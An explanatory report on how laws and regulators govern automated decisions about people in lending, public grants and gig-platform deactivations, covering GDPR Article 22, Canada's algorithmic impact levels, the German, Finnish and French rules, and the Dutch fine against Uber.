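# Rules on what may be automated and when a person must sign off: governing automated decisions in finance, health care, hiring and education

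## What automated decisions are, and how rules about them differ from guardrails

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or influences enough to affect the outcome. Banks use such software to refuse loans, insurers to deny medical claims, employers to reject applicants and dismiss workers, and exam boards to award grades. Some of this software applies a formula written by a programmer, and some uses machine learning to derive rules from past cases. Legislatures and regulators have responded with binding rules on which decisions may be automated, when a person must approve or review one, and what records the organisation must keep.

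Automated decisions are already common in finance. Three-quarters of UK financial firms reported using AI in 2024, and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decisions, according to *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator. Only 2% were fully autonomous, so nearly all of these systems leave people some role in the process. Much of the law concerns how large that role must be.

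### One loan refusal

Suppose someone applies on a bank's website to borrow £5,000. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how a typical system handles the application. The bank has transaction records for past customers, including some who repaid their loans and some who did not. Developers run a machine-learning algorithm on those records to find which patterns went with repayment. This produces a second algorithm, the model, which takes one applicant's history and returns a probability that the applicant will repay, say 0.84.

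To make a decision from that score, the bank needs a threshold, which depends on how much it expects to gain or lose on the loan. If it expects to earn £600 on a loan that the customer repays and to lose £4,000 on one that fails, it breaks even when the probability of repayment, p, satisfies 600p = 4,000(1 − p), which gives a threshold of about 0.87. The applicant's score is below that, so the bank refuses the loan. If the bank expected to lose only £3,000 on a failed loan, the threshold would drop to about 0.83 and the applicant would get the loan with the same score.

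The lender then sends a letter, whose contents depend on the country. In the United States, a lender has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant, and it can't just say that the applicant missed the qualifying score. Under the official interpretation of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". But the lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, or why that mattered. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, a separate statute gives the applicant 60 days to obtain details of the negative information, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains.

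The European Union's 2023 directive on consumer credit gives borrowers a right to human intervention by the lender whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, according to the European Parliament's summary. The directive's text, which Lawplayer reproduces, includes a right to a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic. The word "involves" makes the right to intervention broad, because it covers cases in which a bank employee made the final decision after seeing an automated score. Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported that member states were to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

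### Who took the decision?

The bank could have used software at several points in this process. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2007, updated 2019), a guide for Australian government agencies, distinguishes systems that make a decision, recommend one, guide an official through the relevant facts and law, or only gather facts. A system can also act on the outcome. The bank's software might send the letter and close the file or, elsewhere in the bank, freeze an account on suspicion of fraud.

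If a loan officer reads the score of 0.84 alongside the applicant's payslips and reaches an independent view, the model is decision support. If the officer sees the word "refuse" and departs from it once a year, the refusal is an automated decision because the software is shaping the outcome, even if the bank still calls the model decision support. If nobody looks at the case before the letter goes out, it is a solely automated decision, defined as one with no meaningful human involvement.

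Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) singles out this last category when the effect on the person is legal or similarly significant. Britain has since replaced the general prohibition in its own version with more permissive rules built on safeguards, which took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the solicitor Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO, the British regulator, interprets the new provisions in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft it issued for consultation on 31 March 2026. The draft gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect.

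Under the draft guidance, a loan decision still counts as automated when the bank's managers chose the threshold. The software must first evaluate the applicant's personal information to produce the number that is compared with the threshold. By contrast, when a shop accepts only certain payment cards, people have made the decision and the till merely applies it. Entering the data does not count as human involvement, and neither does designing the system, since the designers finished their work long before the applicant applied.

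The ICO counts human involvement only if a person reviews each case before the decision takes effect, considers the relevant data, understands the system's limits, and has the authority to change the result. Spot checks do not meet this standard because no person is involved in the unchecked cases.

Organisations have a reason to overstate the human role in their systems, and the ICO notes that many classify them as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". According to the legal publisher Chambers, the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many who automate recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, often without realising it. These labels are therefore poor evidence of whether a person makes the decision. How long officers spend on each file and how often they overturn the score are better evidence, although a low overturn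 rate may mean either that the officers are passive or that the model is good.

### A filter and a rule, on the same loan

A guardrail is a technical filter or instruction that makes a system less likely to produce unwanted output. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) describes the usual kinds for language models: lists of banned phrases, classifiers that recognise harmful content, a second model that judges the first one's output, and monitors that can stop a program before it acts. If the bank has a language model draft its refusal letters, a guardrail might block any draft that mentions the applicant's religion or promises a loan the bank has not approved. It will let some bad letters through and block some good ones.

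A policy rule is a binding rule on who or what may make a decision. For example, a legislature or regulator might require a bank to have a named loan officer approve every refusal before it takes effect. The bank is responsible for complying, regardless of who built the software. An inspector can check compliance from the bank's files, and the bank faces a penalty for a breach.

Guardrails and rules about automated decisions cannot replace each other. The letter to our applicant may be courteous and contain no banned phrases, yet still report a refusal based on a postcode that served as a proxy for ethnicity. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that a filter can pass a discriminatory output that looks normal but is unlawful in context. All three work for Luminos.AI, a vendor in this market, but their point does not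 depend on its product. The guardrail also does not settle who at the bank is responsible for the refusal.

An officer can comply with a policy rule that requires only a sign-off and still let through every error the model makes. The officer can approve 300 refusals in a morning, each with a name and a time beside it, and the files will show compliance. A sign-off rule also does nothing to improve the model's score. Unless the bank's software blocks unapproved letters, the rule works mainly through the threat of a later penalty.

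Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, make a similar distinction for AI agents, systems that take actions such as sending messages or making payments. Much safety work makes harmful actions less likely but does not let an auditor determine afterwards whether the system complied with a given policy. They give such a check three possible results: the system complied, it violated the policy, or the records are insufficient to decide. The third result follows whenever the records lack a field that the policy depends on, however many events they contain. For example, if the bank logs the score, the model version and the time of every refusal but not who approved it, the log will not show whether the bank obeyed the sign-off rule.

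Amer and colleagues prove that, for a language model able to produce any finite text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. This is because a perfect filter would itself supply such an algorithm. They show that no such algorithm exists for certain idealised policies, including one that forbids false statements of arithmetic. By contrast, a program can easily check whether an approval field contains an officer's name. The theorem gives no error rate for real filters, which may be accurate enough to be useful. Nor does a filled-in field prove that anyone thought about the case, and Amer and colleagues warn against a "token human-in-the-loop".

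### The word "guardrail" outside engineering

"Guardrail" has no settled legal meaning. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) stretches it to technical, procedural and ethical boundaries, human oversight included. Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger go further in a book on decision-making: the Berkman Klein Center's *Guardrails* announcement describes their subject as the norms, limits on information and consequences that steer human choices. In Australia the word meant legal duties. The government proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk AI in September 2024, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute recounts, and abandoned the plan in December 2025, according to Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*

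*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) uses "guardrail" in the sense most confusing for this report, almost the opposite of what engineers mean by it. In the paper, a guardrail means a fixed, bright-line regulation, such as a ban on using AI to process job applications. Coglianese and Crum think such rules suit AI badly because a regulator would have to know in advance which designs and outcomes are acceptable. In their example, a ban on racial variables fails if the model picks up the same information from zip codes. They would rather require firms to manage their own risks under continuous human oversight.

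The objection is strong against rules about how a model must work. It is weaker against rules about who decides, since a legislature can require a loan officer's approval without knowing anything about the model. But it still applies, because requiring approval does not address the zip codes.

### Four kinds of rule, and a separate question

The strictest kind of rule bans automation. It creates a non-automatable decision, which a person must make however accurate the software is. In the loan example, such a rule might let the bank approve applications by machine but require an officer to make any decision to refuse one.

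A sign-off rule is weaker. The software may propose the refusal, but a named person must approve it before it takes effect. The two kinds of rule are easy to tell apart on paper, but they can be hard to distinguish in a busy office, where an officer who must "decide" with a score on the screen may do exactly the same thing as one who must "approve" the software's proposal.

With human review on request, a bank's software can refuse an application, and a person reconsiders it only if the applicant asks. The EU credit directive works this way. Review on request costs much less than sign-off because most people never ask. Its weakness is that applicants have little reason to ask if they do not know that software was involved or cannot tell from the letter what went wrong.

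Record-keeping duties require an organisation to store a decision's inputs and output, which version of the system ran, and who reviewed it and why. They need not restrict automation. The American duty to give accurate reasons is similar. A lender can meet it without anyone having looked at the application, but only if the lender knows which factors its model scored. The other three kinds of rule also depend on records, for the reason Nian and colleagues give.

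A bank could have an officer sign every refusal, review every complaint and keep perfect files, and still turn down one ethnic group at twice the rate of another. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule that is neutral on its face produces a much worse result for one protected group. The bank could narrow the gap by lending more to the group that does worse, or by refusing more people in the group that does better, known as levelling down. People disagree about whether the law should cover disparate impact at all. In April 2026 the CFPB removed it from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July, but courts may not agree with the agency's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

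### Why reserve a decision to a person

The most practical argument is that a person can use discretion. Our applicant may have missed payments during an illness that is now over, and an officer with discretion can take that into account. The Commonwealth Ombudsman defends discretion in public administration as a way to avoid the unjust results of applying a provision inflexibly. Caetano and colleagues list the loss of discretion among the main changes when a machine replaces front-line staff.

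The argument from dignity is that people should be heard as individuals. A score treats an applicant as one of a group of similar customers, and the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that what is true of the group may not be true of the person. A more accurate model would not fully satisfy people who hold this view. The ICO also cites survey figures showing that 91% of UK adults have concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human input.

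The third reason, accountability, is weaker than it looks. A named officer can explain a refusal and answer for it, but a law can make someone answerable without making that person decide. For example, the Ombudsman's guide recommends that legislation authorising automated decisions name the office-holder with ultimate responsibility for them. The fourth reason is error, since an officer's mistake usually harms one applicant, while a fault in a model or its data can affect everyone the model scores.

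On the other hand, human judgment is an unreliable standard. People get tired, they have prejudices and interests, and two officers may treat the same file differently. A model applies the same criteria to every file, and the bank can test and correct them. Human decisions also take time, which matters to someone who needs the money this week. They cost money too, and the bank will either pass that cost on to borrowers or make fewer small loans.

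Another objection is that a decision reserved for a person may still, in effect, be made by the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. An officer with this bias will pass on the model's errors, and the applicant will wait longer for the same refusal.

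## Government decisions: Canada's impact levels and European bans on automating discretion

A person who is refused a disability grant by their government usually has nowhere else to apply, whereas someone refused a bank loan can try another bank. Several governments have therefore written rules for their own automated decisions. Canada scores each system for risk and sets the required safeguards according to the score. Germany and Finland forbid full automation of decisions that call for judgement, however low the risk, and France bars courts from using one kind of software assessment in their rulings.

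### Whom Canada's directive binds

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and required compliance from April 2020. The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, last updated in June 2025. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency because of the agency's founding statute. This is a large gap, since tax authorities make decisions in bulk.

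The directive applies to systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones that it has significantly changed. It covers only systems that make or support an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies even when an officer makes the final decision, so it covers software that only summarises an applicant's file for the officer. It also covers pilot projects whose output affects real people.

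Software that applies a clear statutory criterion is exempt because it does not replace anyone's judgement. For example, the department does not have to assess a program that rejects applicants under 18 if the regulation sets that age limit.

### From questionnaire to impact level

Before a system goes into use, the responsible official, normally an assistant deputy minister, must complete a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and publish the results. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77.

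A hypothetical department pays grants to disabled people who need to adapt their homes. A model reads each application and the medical evidence, rates the applicant's need, and recommends payment or refusal. The maximum scores below are real, but the department's scores are invented.

| Risk area | What the questions cover | Maximum | Grant system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, effects on disabled people, risk of exploitation | 22 | 13 |
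| System | What it can do, who built it, who answers for it | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its output, whether it goes on learning | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | The kind of decision and the line of business | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible | 52 | 29 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, checks for bias | 55 | 26 |
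| Total | | 169 | 92 |

The department divides 92 by 169 and gets 54%. Scores up to 25% fall in level I (little or no impact), 26–50% in level II (moderate), 51–75% in level III (high) and higher scores in level IV (very high). The grant system is therefore at level III.

The department can still lower that level through its answers about mitigation, which cover matters such as consultation, data quality, audit trails, appeal routes and privacy. If it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), it deducts 15% from its risk score. The 92 points then become 78.2, or 46%, and the system drops to level II.

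The level determines the safeguards. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set them as follows:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to applicants | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published documentation of the system | As level III |
| Explanation | General explanation, published | Individual explanation with each refusal | As level II | As level II |
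| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

For a grant applicant, the main difference between levels II and III is who makes the final decision. At level II the model can refuse the grant on its own, while at level III an officer must decide the case, and the directive also requires people to intervene at specific points earlier in the process. At both levels, an outside expert reviews the system and a refused applicant receives an explanation.

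The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The changes include more transparency, more accountability for senior officials, and stronger testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The amended text still requires a person to make the final decision only at levels III and IV (Mabkhout, 2026, *Directive*). Departments must now also test for factors that could infringe people's rights and freedoms.

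The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from the previous November, proposed notices even at level I, a record of every complaint and every time a person overrode the system, and peer review of the impact assessment as well as the software. If officers at level III had overturned 3 of 20,000 recommendations, an inspector could use the override records to spot this and ask why.

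### Evidence on compliance

Departments had published only 32 assessments when Mabkhout checked the government's portal in 2026. The government's first AI register, published in 2025, lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. Mabkhout infers that the directive's effects have been fairly limited so far. The two figures do not give a compliance rate, though, because the register includes systems that departments are only studying, and many of the others may have nothing to do with administrative decisions. To count the missing assessments, an auditor would need a list of the systems the directive covers and the date each went into use.

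Weak enforcement may be part of the explanation. The directive binds departments internally, and the Treasury Board can pressure them through their funding, but the directive gives the people affected no remedy. Our applicant could challenge the refusal in court under ordinary administrative law, but could not sue over a missing questionnaire. Mabkhout thinks the assistant deputy minister would probably be the only person answerable for a breach, and only if someone chose to impose a sanction.

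Published assessments let outsiders see and dispute what a department claimed about its system. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns software that helps manage the employment insurance workload. The software scored 30 risk points under an earlier version of the questionnaire, which put it at level I, with no peer review and no notice to claimants. That score is harder to compare with newer ones because officials have repeatedly revised the questions and the scoring, as the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* recounts.

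### Can a department choose its own level?

The department that wants the software also fills in the questionnaire. It has reason to prefer a low score, because officers' time is expensive and a level IV system needs the Treasury Board's approval. A team can lower the score without lying by resolving each doubtful answer among the 106 in its own favour.

The official scoring instructions tell departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is prudent for questions about mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But on questions about risk, a department that has never looked into how a refusal affects people could get a lower risk score than one that has.

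The other problem is that the impact and decision areas together carry at most 60 of the 169 points, or 36%. A system with the worst possible effects on people would therefore stay at level II unless it also scored points for its data, its algorithm or the way the department runs the project. It would probably score some of those points, since grave decisions tend to involve sensitive personal data. Still, the threshold for human involvement depends heavily on factors other than the decision's effect on the person.

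The 15% deduction makes this worse because any project with 87 to 99 risk points that earns it falls from level III to level II. The department may have earned it by consulting widely, keeping good audit trails and protecting privacy. These measures are worthwhile, but none of them gives an officer the chance to notice that the model has misread a medical report.

Defenders of the tool can reasonably reply that a department has to earn 80% of the mitigation points, so one or two easy measures are not enough to get the lower level. Because the answers are published, journalists, unions and opposition politicians can spot false ones. From level II upwards, an outside expert also examines the system, as the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms. A score also lets the government regulate a photo-sorting tool and an asylum system under one directive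 without listing every use in advance, whereas the EU's AI Act assigns its high-risk category largely from a list of uses.

These replies support keeping the questionnaire as a way to find risks, but they defend less convincingly the use of its total score to decide whether a person must be involved. If a statute said that only an officer may refuse a disability grant, that rule would apply whatever the answers on the questionnaire.

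### Germany, Finland and France

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has contained such a rule since January 2017. Under section 35a, an authority may issue an administrative act, such as a permit or an order, entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves "weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum" (neither discretion nor a margin of assessment). *Ermessen* is the freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions are met. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is latitude in judging whether they are met, which German courts recognise in a few areas, such as marking examinations.

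Suppose the grant statute says the authority "may" pay for reasonable adaptations. The authority has discretion, so under section 35a the software can't decide alone, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. If the statute instead says the authority "shall" pay €5,000 to everyone with a particular medical certificate, the software can decide alone once a legal provision allows it.

Section 35a is a general rule, but tax and social security have their own codes. Under the tax code, an authority may assess a return wholly by computer unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can supply that reason by writing in a designated free-text field on the return, and an official must then look at the matter. The social security code has a similar test and does not mention discretion. In these two areas, which affect almost everyone, German law sends unusual cases to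 an official instead of barring automation for a whole class of decisions.

In 2019 a Finnish deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the Tax Administration's automated decisions lacked an adequate basis in law. Parliament then amended the Administrative Procedure Act, with effect from 1 May 2023. An authority may now decide a matter automatically if it has assessed in advance that nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration ("tapauskohtaista harkintaa"), or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. In the grant example, an official could determine that the applicant needs a ramp, and software could then calculate the amount and issue the decision.

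Unlike German law, the Finnish act explicitly requires the software to follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance. A model that derives its own criteria from past cases therefore may not make decisions, even in a matter with no room for judgement. Anyone who receives an automated decision must also be able to request a free review, unless the decision simply grants what they asked for.

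Each Finnish agency decides for itself which of its matters need no individual consideration, much as Canadian departments score the risk of their own systems. But the Finnish decision is a legal one that an applicant can contest in an appeal, while an applicant in Canada has no comparable way to contest a risk score.

France has had a narrower prohibition since its first data protection act, in 1978. Under the current article 47, no court decision involving an assessment of a person's behaviour may have as its basis ("avoir pour fondement") automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. For most other decisions, the article forbids relying on such processing only as the sole basis ("seul fondement"). A French judge who bases a sentence on software's prediction that the defendant will reoffend therefore breaks the rule, even though the judge signed the sentence.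 Compliance is hard to verify because a judge might be swayed by the prediction but give other reasons in the judgment.

French administrative bodies have more freedom. Since 2018 they have been able to make individual decisions by algorithm alone, as long as they avoid sensitive data, tell the person that they used an algorithm, and can explain in detail how it worked in that person's case. They may not use software alone to decide an administrative appeal. The French, German and Finnish rules all rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets national law authorise solely automated decisions.

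Senators challenged the French provisions before the Constitutional Council, which upheld them on 12 June 2018 in decision 2018-765 DC. The senators argued that, with algorithms that rewrite their own rules, the administration would apply rules that nobody had adopted. The Council answered that the act permits only rules and criteria that the authority has defined beforehand. It concluded that an administrative decision may not rest exclusively on algorithms that can themselves revise the rules they apply ("susceptibles de réviser eux-mêmes les règles qu'ils appliquent") without the authority's control and validation.

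A system that updated itself after every application would fail the last condition, but an agency could train a model, freeze it, examine it and approve each new version before use. The ruling therefore does not prohibit machine learning as such. The duty to explain a decision in detail may be a greater obstacle, since an agency can approve a model with millions of parameters without being able to say why the model refused a particular grant.

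### The argument that discretion cannot be automated

The German and Finnish rules rest on an old idea in administrative law. A legislature grants discretion because it cannot foresee every fact that ought to matter, so the official must consider whatever facts the case presents. An official who settles the outcome beforehand has not exercised that discretion. Mabkhout explains that Canadian courts intervene when an authority applies an internal directive so rigidly that it gives up its discretion. A program with fixed criteria would apply them that rigidly in every case.

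Agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales should assume that discretionary decision-making "can never be fully automated", according to the state ombudsman's *What to consider when introducing or reviewing automated decision-making (ADM) systems*.

The argument was stronger when all such programs applied fixed criteria. Suppose an applicant writes that she needs a ramp at once because her husband, who used to carry her up the steps, has died. A language model can read the letter, treat the death as relevant and recommend an urgent payment, even though nobody wrote a rule about widowhood. An objection that software ignores unforeseen facts applies less to this system than to a tired official with a checklist.

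One reply is that discretion is a matter of legal authority, not skill. Parliament gave the choice to an authority whose officials answer for it, and a model does not gain that power by imitating their reasoning well. On this view, the German rule is easier to apply than it first appears. A court checks whether the statute gave the authority a choice and, if so, whether an official made it, without having to decide whether a model really exercises judgement.

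Another reply is that a model can write a persuasive paragraph about the widow's circumstances that has little to do with what produced its recommendation. This is a serious defect in a legal system that tests decisions by their reasons. Officials also rationalise their decisions afterwards, but an appeal body can at least question them about what happened.

Neither reply makes the boundary clear. Many statutes use words such as "reasonable" or "reliable", which call for evaluation even where the authority has no choice about the outcome. German courts usually treat applying these words as a legal question with one correct answer and review the authority's answer in full, so the authority has no margin of assessment. Section 35a's wording therefore allows software to decide whether a trader is "reliable", if another provision authorises it, but forbids it to make even a trivial discretionary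 choice. Finland's test handles this better because it depends on whether the matter needs individual consideration, not on its doctrinal category.

A legislature can also avoid a ban on automating discretionary decisions by removing the discretion. If it replaces "may pay for reasonable adaptations" with a flat €5,000, software can handle every claim. Applicants will get their money sooner, but some will get too little to pay for what they need, such as a ramp. A government that wants to automate therefore has a reason to abolish the individual judgement that the ban was meant to protect.

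The easiest way around the German prohibition is to leave the discretion in place and have an official confirm refusals that a model recommends, because Section 35a covers only acts that software issues entirely on its own. The NSW Ombudsman warns against nominal human involvement. Its criteria for genuine involvement are close to the ICO's and include enough time to consider the case. Section 35a sets no standard for human involvement. Canada's directive also covers software that only recommends, so a department using this arrangement would have to publish an assessment of the system.

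## Uber's automatic driver deactivations and Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, on which the French, German and Finnish rules rely, also binds private companies. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for violating the article. Uber's software had cut drivers off from the app, and so from their income, before anyone looked at their cases. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, and it concerned data transfers. Uber has appealed.

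### From a French complaint to a Dutch fine

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The complaint covered automatic disconnections, poor information about personal data, and transfers of that data outside the EU. It was filed in 2020 and supplemented in 2021, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers obtain their data from Uber, dates the complaint to 2019 in its press release, *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)* (2026).

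The case moved to the Netherlands because the GDPR gives the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment. The AP investigated with the CNIL's help and issued three fines over the same complaint: €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States, and the August 2026 fine.

Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. Sterling's Reuters article, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, explains that the software suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as making a needless detour to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Low ratings also triggered suspensions and, if they persisted, permanent removal. The AP found that this went on between 2018 and 2022 and has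 since stopped, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. The AP also found that Uber had separately breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions.

Uber disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never made them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated any permanent deactivation. The last claim contradicts the AP. Uber also says that the AP examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026).

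Uber calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year out of five and leaves out drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published its own total, so outsiders cannot tell how many drivers lost income or for how long.

A GDPR fine of this kind can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine was about €1.78 billion, and the AP imposed 46% of that. A court could agree that Uber broke the law and still reduce the fine. The advertising trade publication PPC Land (2026) reports that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines has been annulled or is under challenge. On 8 October 2026 the EDPB reported that there was no final judgment on Uber's appeal.

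### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) divides the rule into four conditions: there is a decision, it has only one basis, that basis is automated data processing, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Although the rule is worded as a right, European regulators read it as a prohibition, which a company must obey whether or not anyone objects.

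Deactivating an account is a decision, and Uber's software made it using data about trips and ratings. The decision was solely automated because, according to the CNIL, there was a "complete absence of human intervention".

The remaining condition is that the decision has a legal or "similarly significant" effect. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives a court ruling and a decision on a pension as examples of legal effects. Permanent removal also has a legal effect, because it ends the driver's contract with Uber. A suspension leaves the contract in place, so it meets the condition only if its effect is similarly significant. The regulators say it is, because a driver with a blocked account cannot take rides or earn money.

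Uber's point that suspensions were usually brief is relevant because the European regulators' guidelines on Article 22 treat a prolonged or permanent impact as one sign of a significant effect. A driver who is back on the road within an hour has lost little. But a suspended driver may not know whether the block will last an hour or a month, and the car payments fall due either way. Uber's argument is much stronger for short suspensions than for long ones, and without figures on their length, nobody outside the case can tell how many were short.

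### The exceptions and their price

Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents.

The exception for decisions authorised by law matters mostly to governments. In October 2024 the Dutch authority answered a question about whether the automated handling of tax returns needed further legislation. It described automated decisions as indispensable to public bodies in practice, but warned of great risks (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). The regulator that fined Uber therefore accepts automation in principle, but expects a legislature to have authorised it.

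Consent would have been a poor basis for Uber, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given and a driver who must click "agree" to keep working has little real choice.

The most promising exception for a platform is the one for decisions necessary for a contract. Uber could argue that fraud costs customers money immediately and that no team could check every suspicious trip in time. But regulators consider an automated decision necessary only if no less intrusive method would work, and Uber now says that its process includes human reviews, which suggests that a less intrusive method does work. A platform might still justify an automatic hold on a driver's account for an hour or two while an employee looks at the case. It would be much harder to justify a hold that lasted until the driver complained.

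Under paragraph 3, a company that relies on contract or consent must also provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain its own suitable safeguards. Paragraph 4 adds stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

These safeguards amount to human review on request, and they do not replace an exception. Uber said in its defence that drivers could dispute a suspension. If no exception applied, the option to dispute a suspension would not have made it lawful, because the general rule requires a person to be involved before the decision takes effect. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said in a statement, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Dutch Data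 Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*).

### An old rule that few people used

The word "solely" in Article 22 goes back to the "sole basis" rule in France's 1978 act. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended a similar rule to all member states.

Hardly anyone applied the 1995 rule. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an older article that its authors reposted that year, calls it a "dead letter" and suggests that Article 22 could plausibly become one too. For several years that assessment looked right. Legislatures still kept copying the idea. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) discusses 19 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, 12 of which include a right to human intervention.

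One reason for the neglect is that much software supplements human judgement, and such systems appear to fall outside the rule. Companies could also use this to avoid the rule at little cost. If a platform's software flags 1,000 drivers a week, one employee spending 30 seconds on each could click "confirm" on all of them in a little over eight hours, for about a day's wages. If those clicks counted as human involvement, the platform would need no exception and would owe the drivers none of the safeguards in paragraph 3, though they would lose their accounts just as before.

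### When does a human reviewer count?

The European regulators' guidelines try to close this gap. As the Dutch legal scholar Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, human involvement must be meaningful rather than symbolic, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, uses a similar test.

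The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test to Uber on 4 April 2023, three years before the AP's fine. Uber had permanently deactivated four drivers' accounts after accusing them of fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that a program looked for fraud using dozens of rules and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required the team to examine other facts and circumstances as well as the software's output.

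A lower court had accepted this in March 2021, finding enough human intervention, as Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* recounts. The appeal court disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber's staff had worked remotely from Kraków and had not heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the staff had. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam* quotes the court's conclusion that the staff's part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber also could not give examples or numbers of cases in which the staff had contacted a suspended driver and decided after a conversation.

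The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the court found that this made real human intervention plausible enough.

The court ruled against Uber because the company could not show that its staff in Kraków had studied the files. Uber had a written protocol, but that was not evidence of what the reviewers did. The court did not establish that they were careless, and they may have studied every file. Requiring the company to prove the review took place makes the test easier to enforce, because the company holds the records and the driver does not. A platform that logged its reviews in detail would have evidence to show a judge.

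An interview with the driver is a less convincing marker of meaningful human review. A reviewer who compares the GPS trace with that day's road closures may help an innocent driver more than one who makes a two-minute scripted call. If courts give too much weight to personal contact, companies will add scripted calls. Even a reviewer with time and authority may defer to the software, and the evidence on rubber-stamping suggests this is common.

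### The explanation depends on the same test

The drivers had also asked how the software worked. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but the Amsterdam court held that this applies only to decisions that are solely automated. The three drivers whose deactivations met that test were therefore entitled to an explanation, but the driver whom Uber had interviewed was not.

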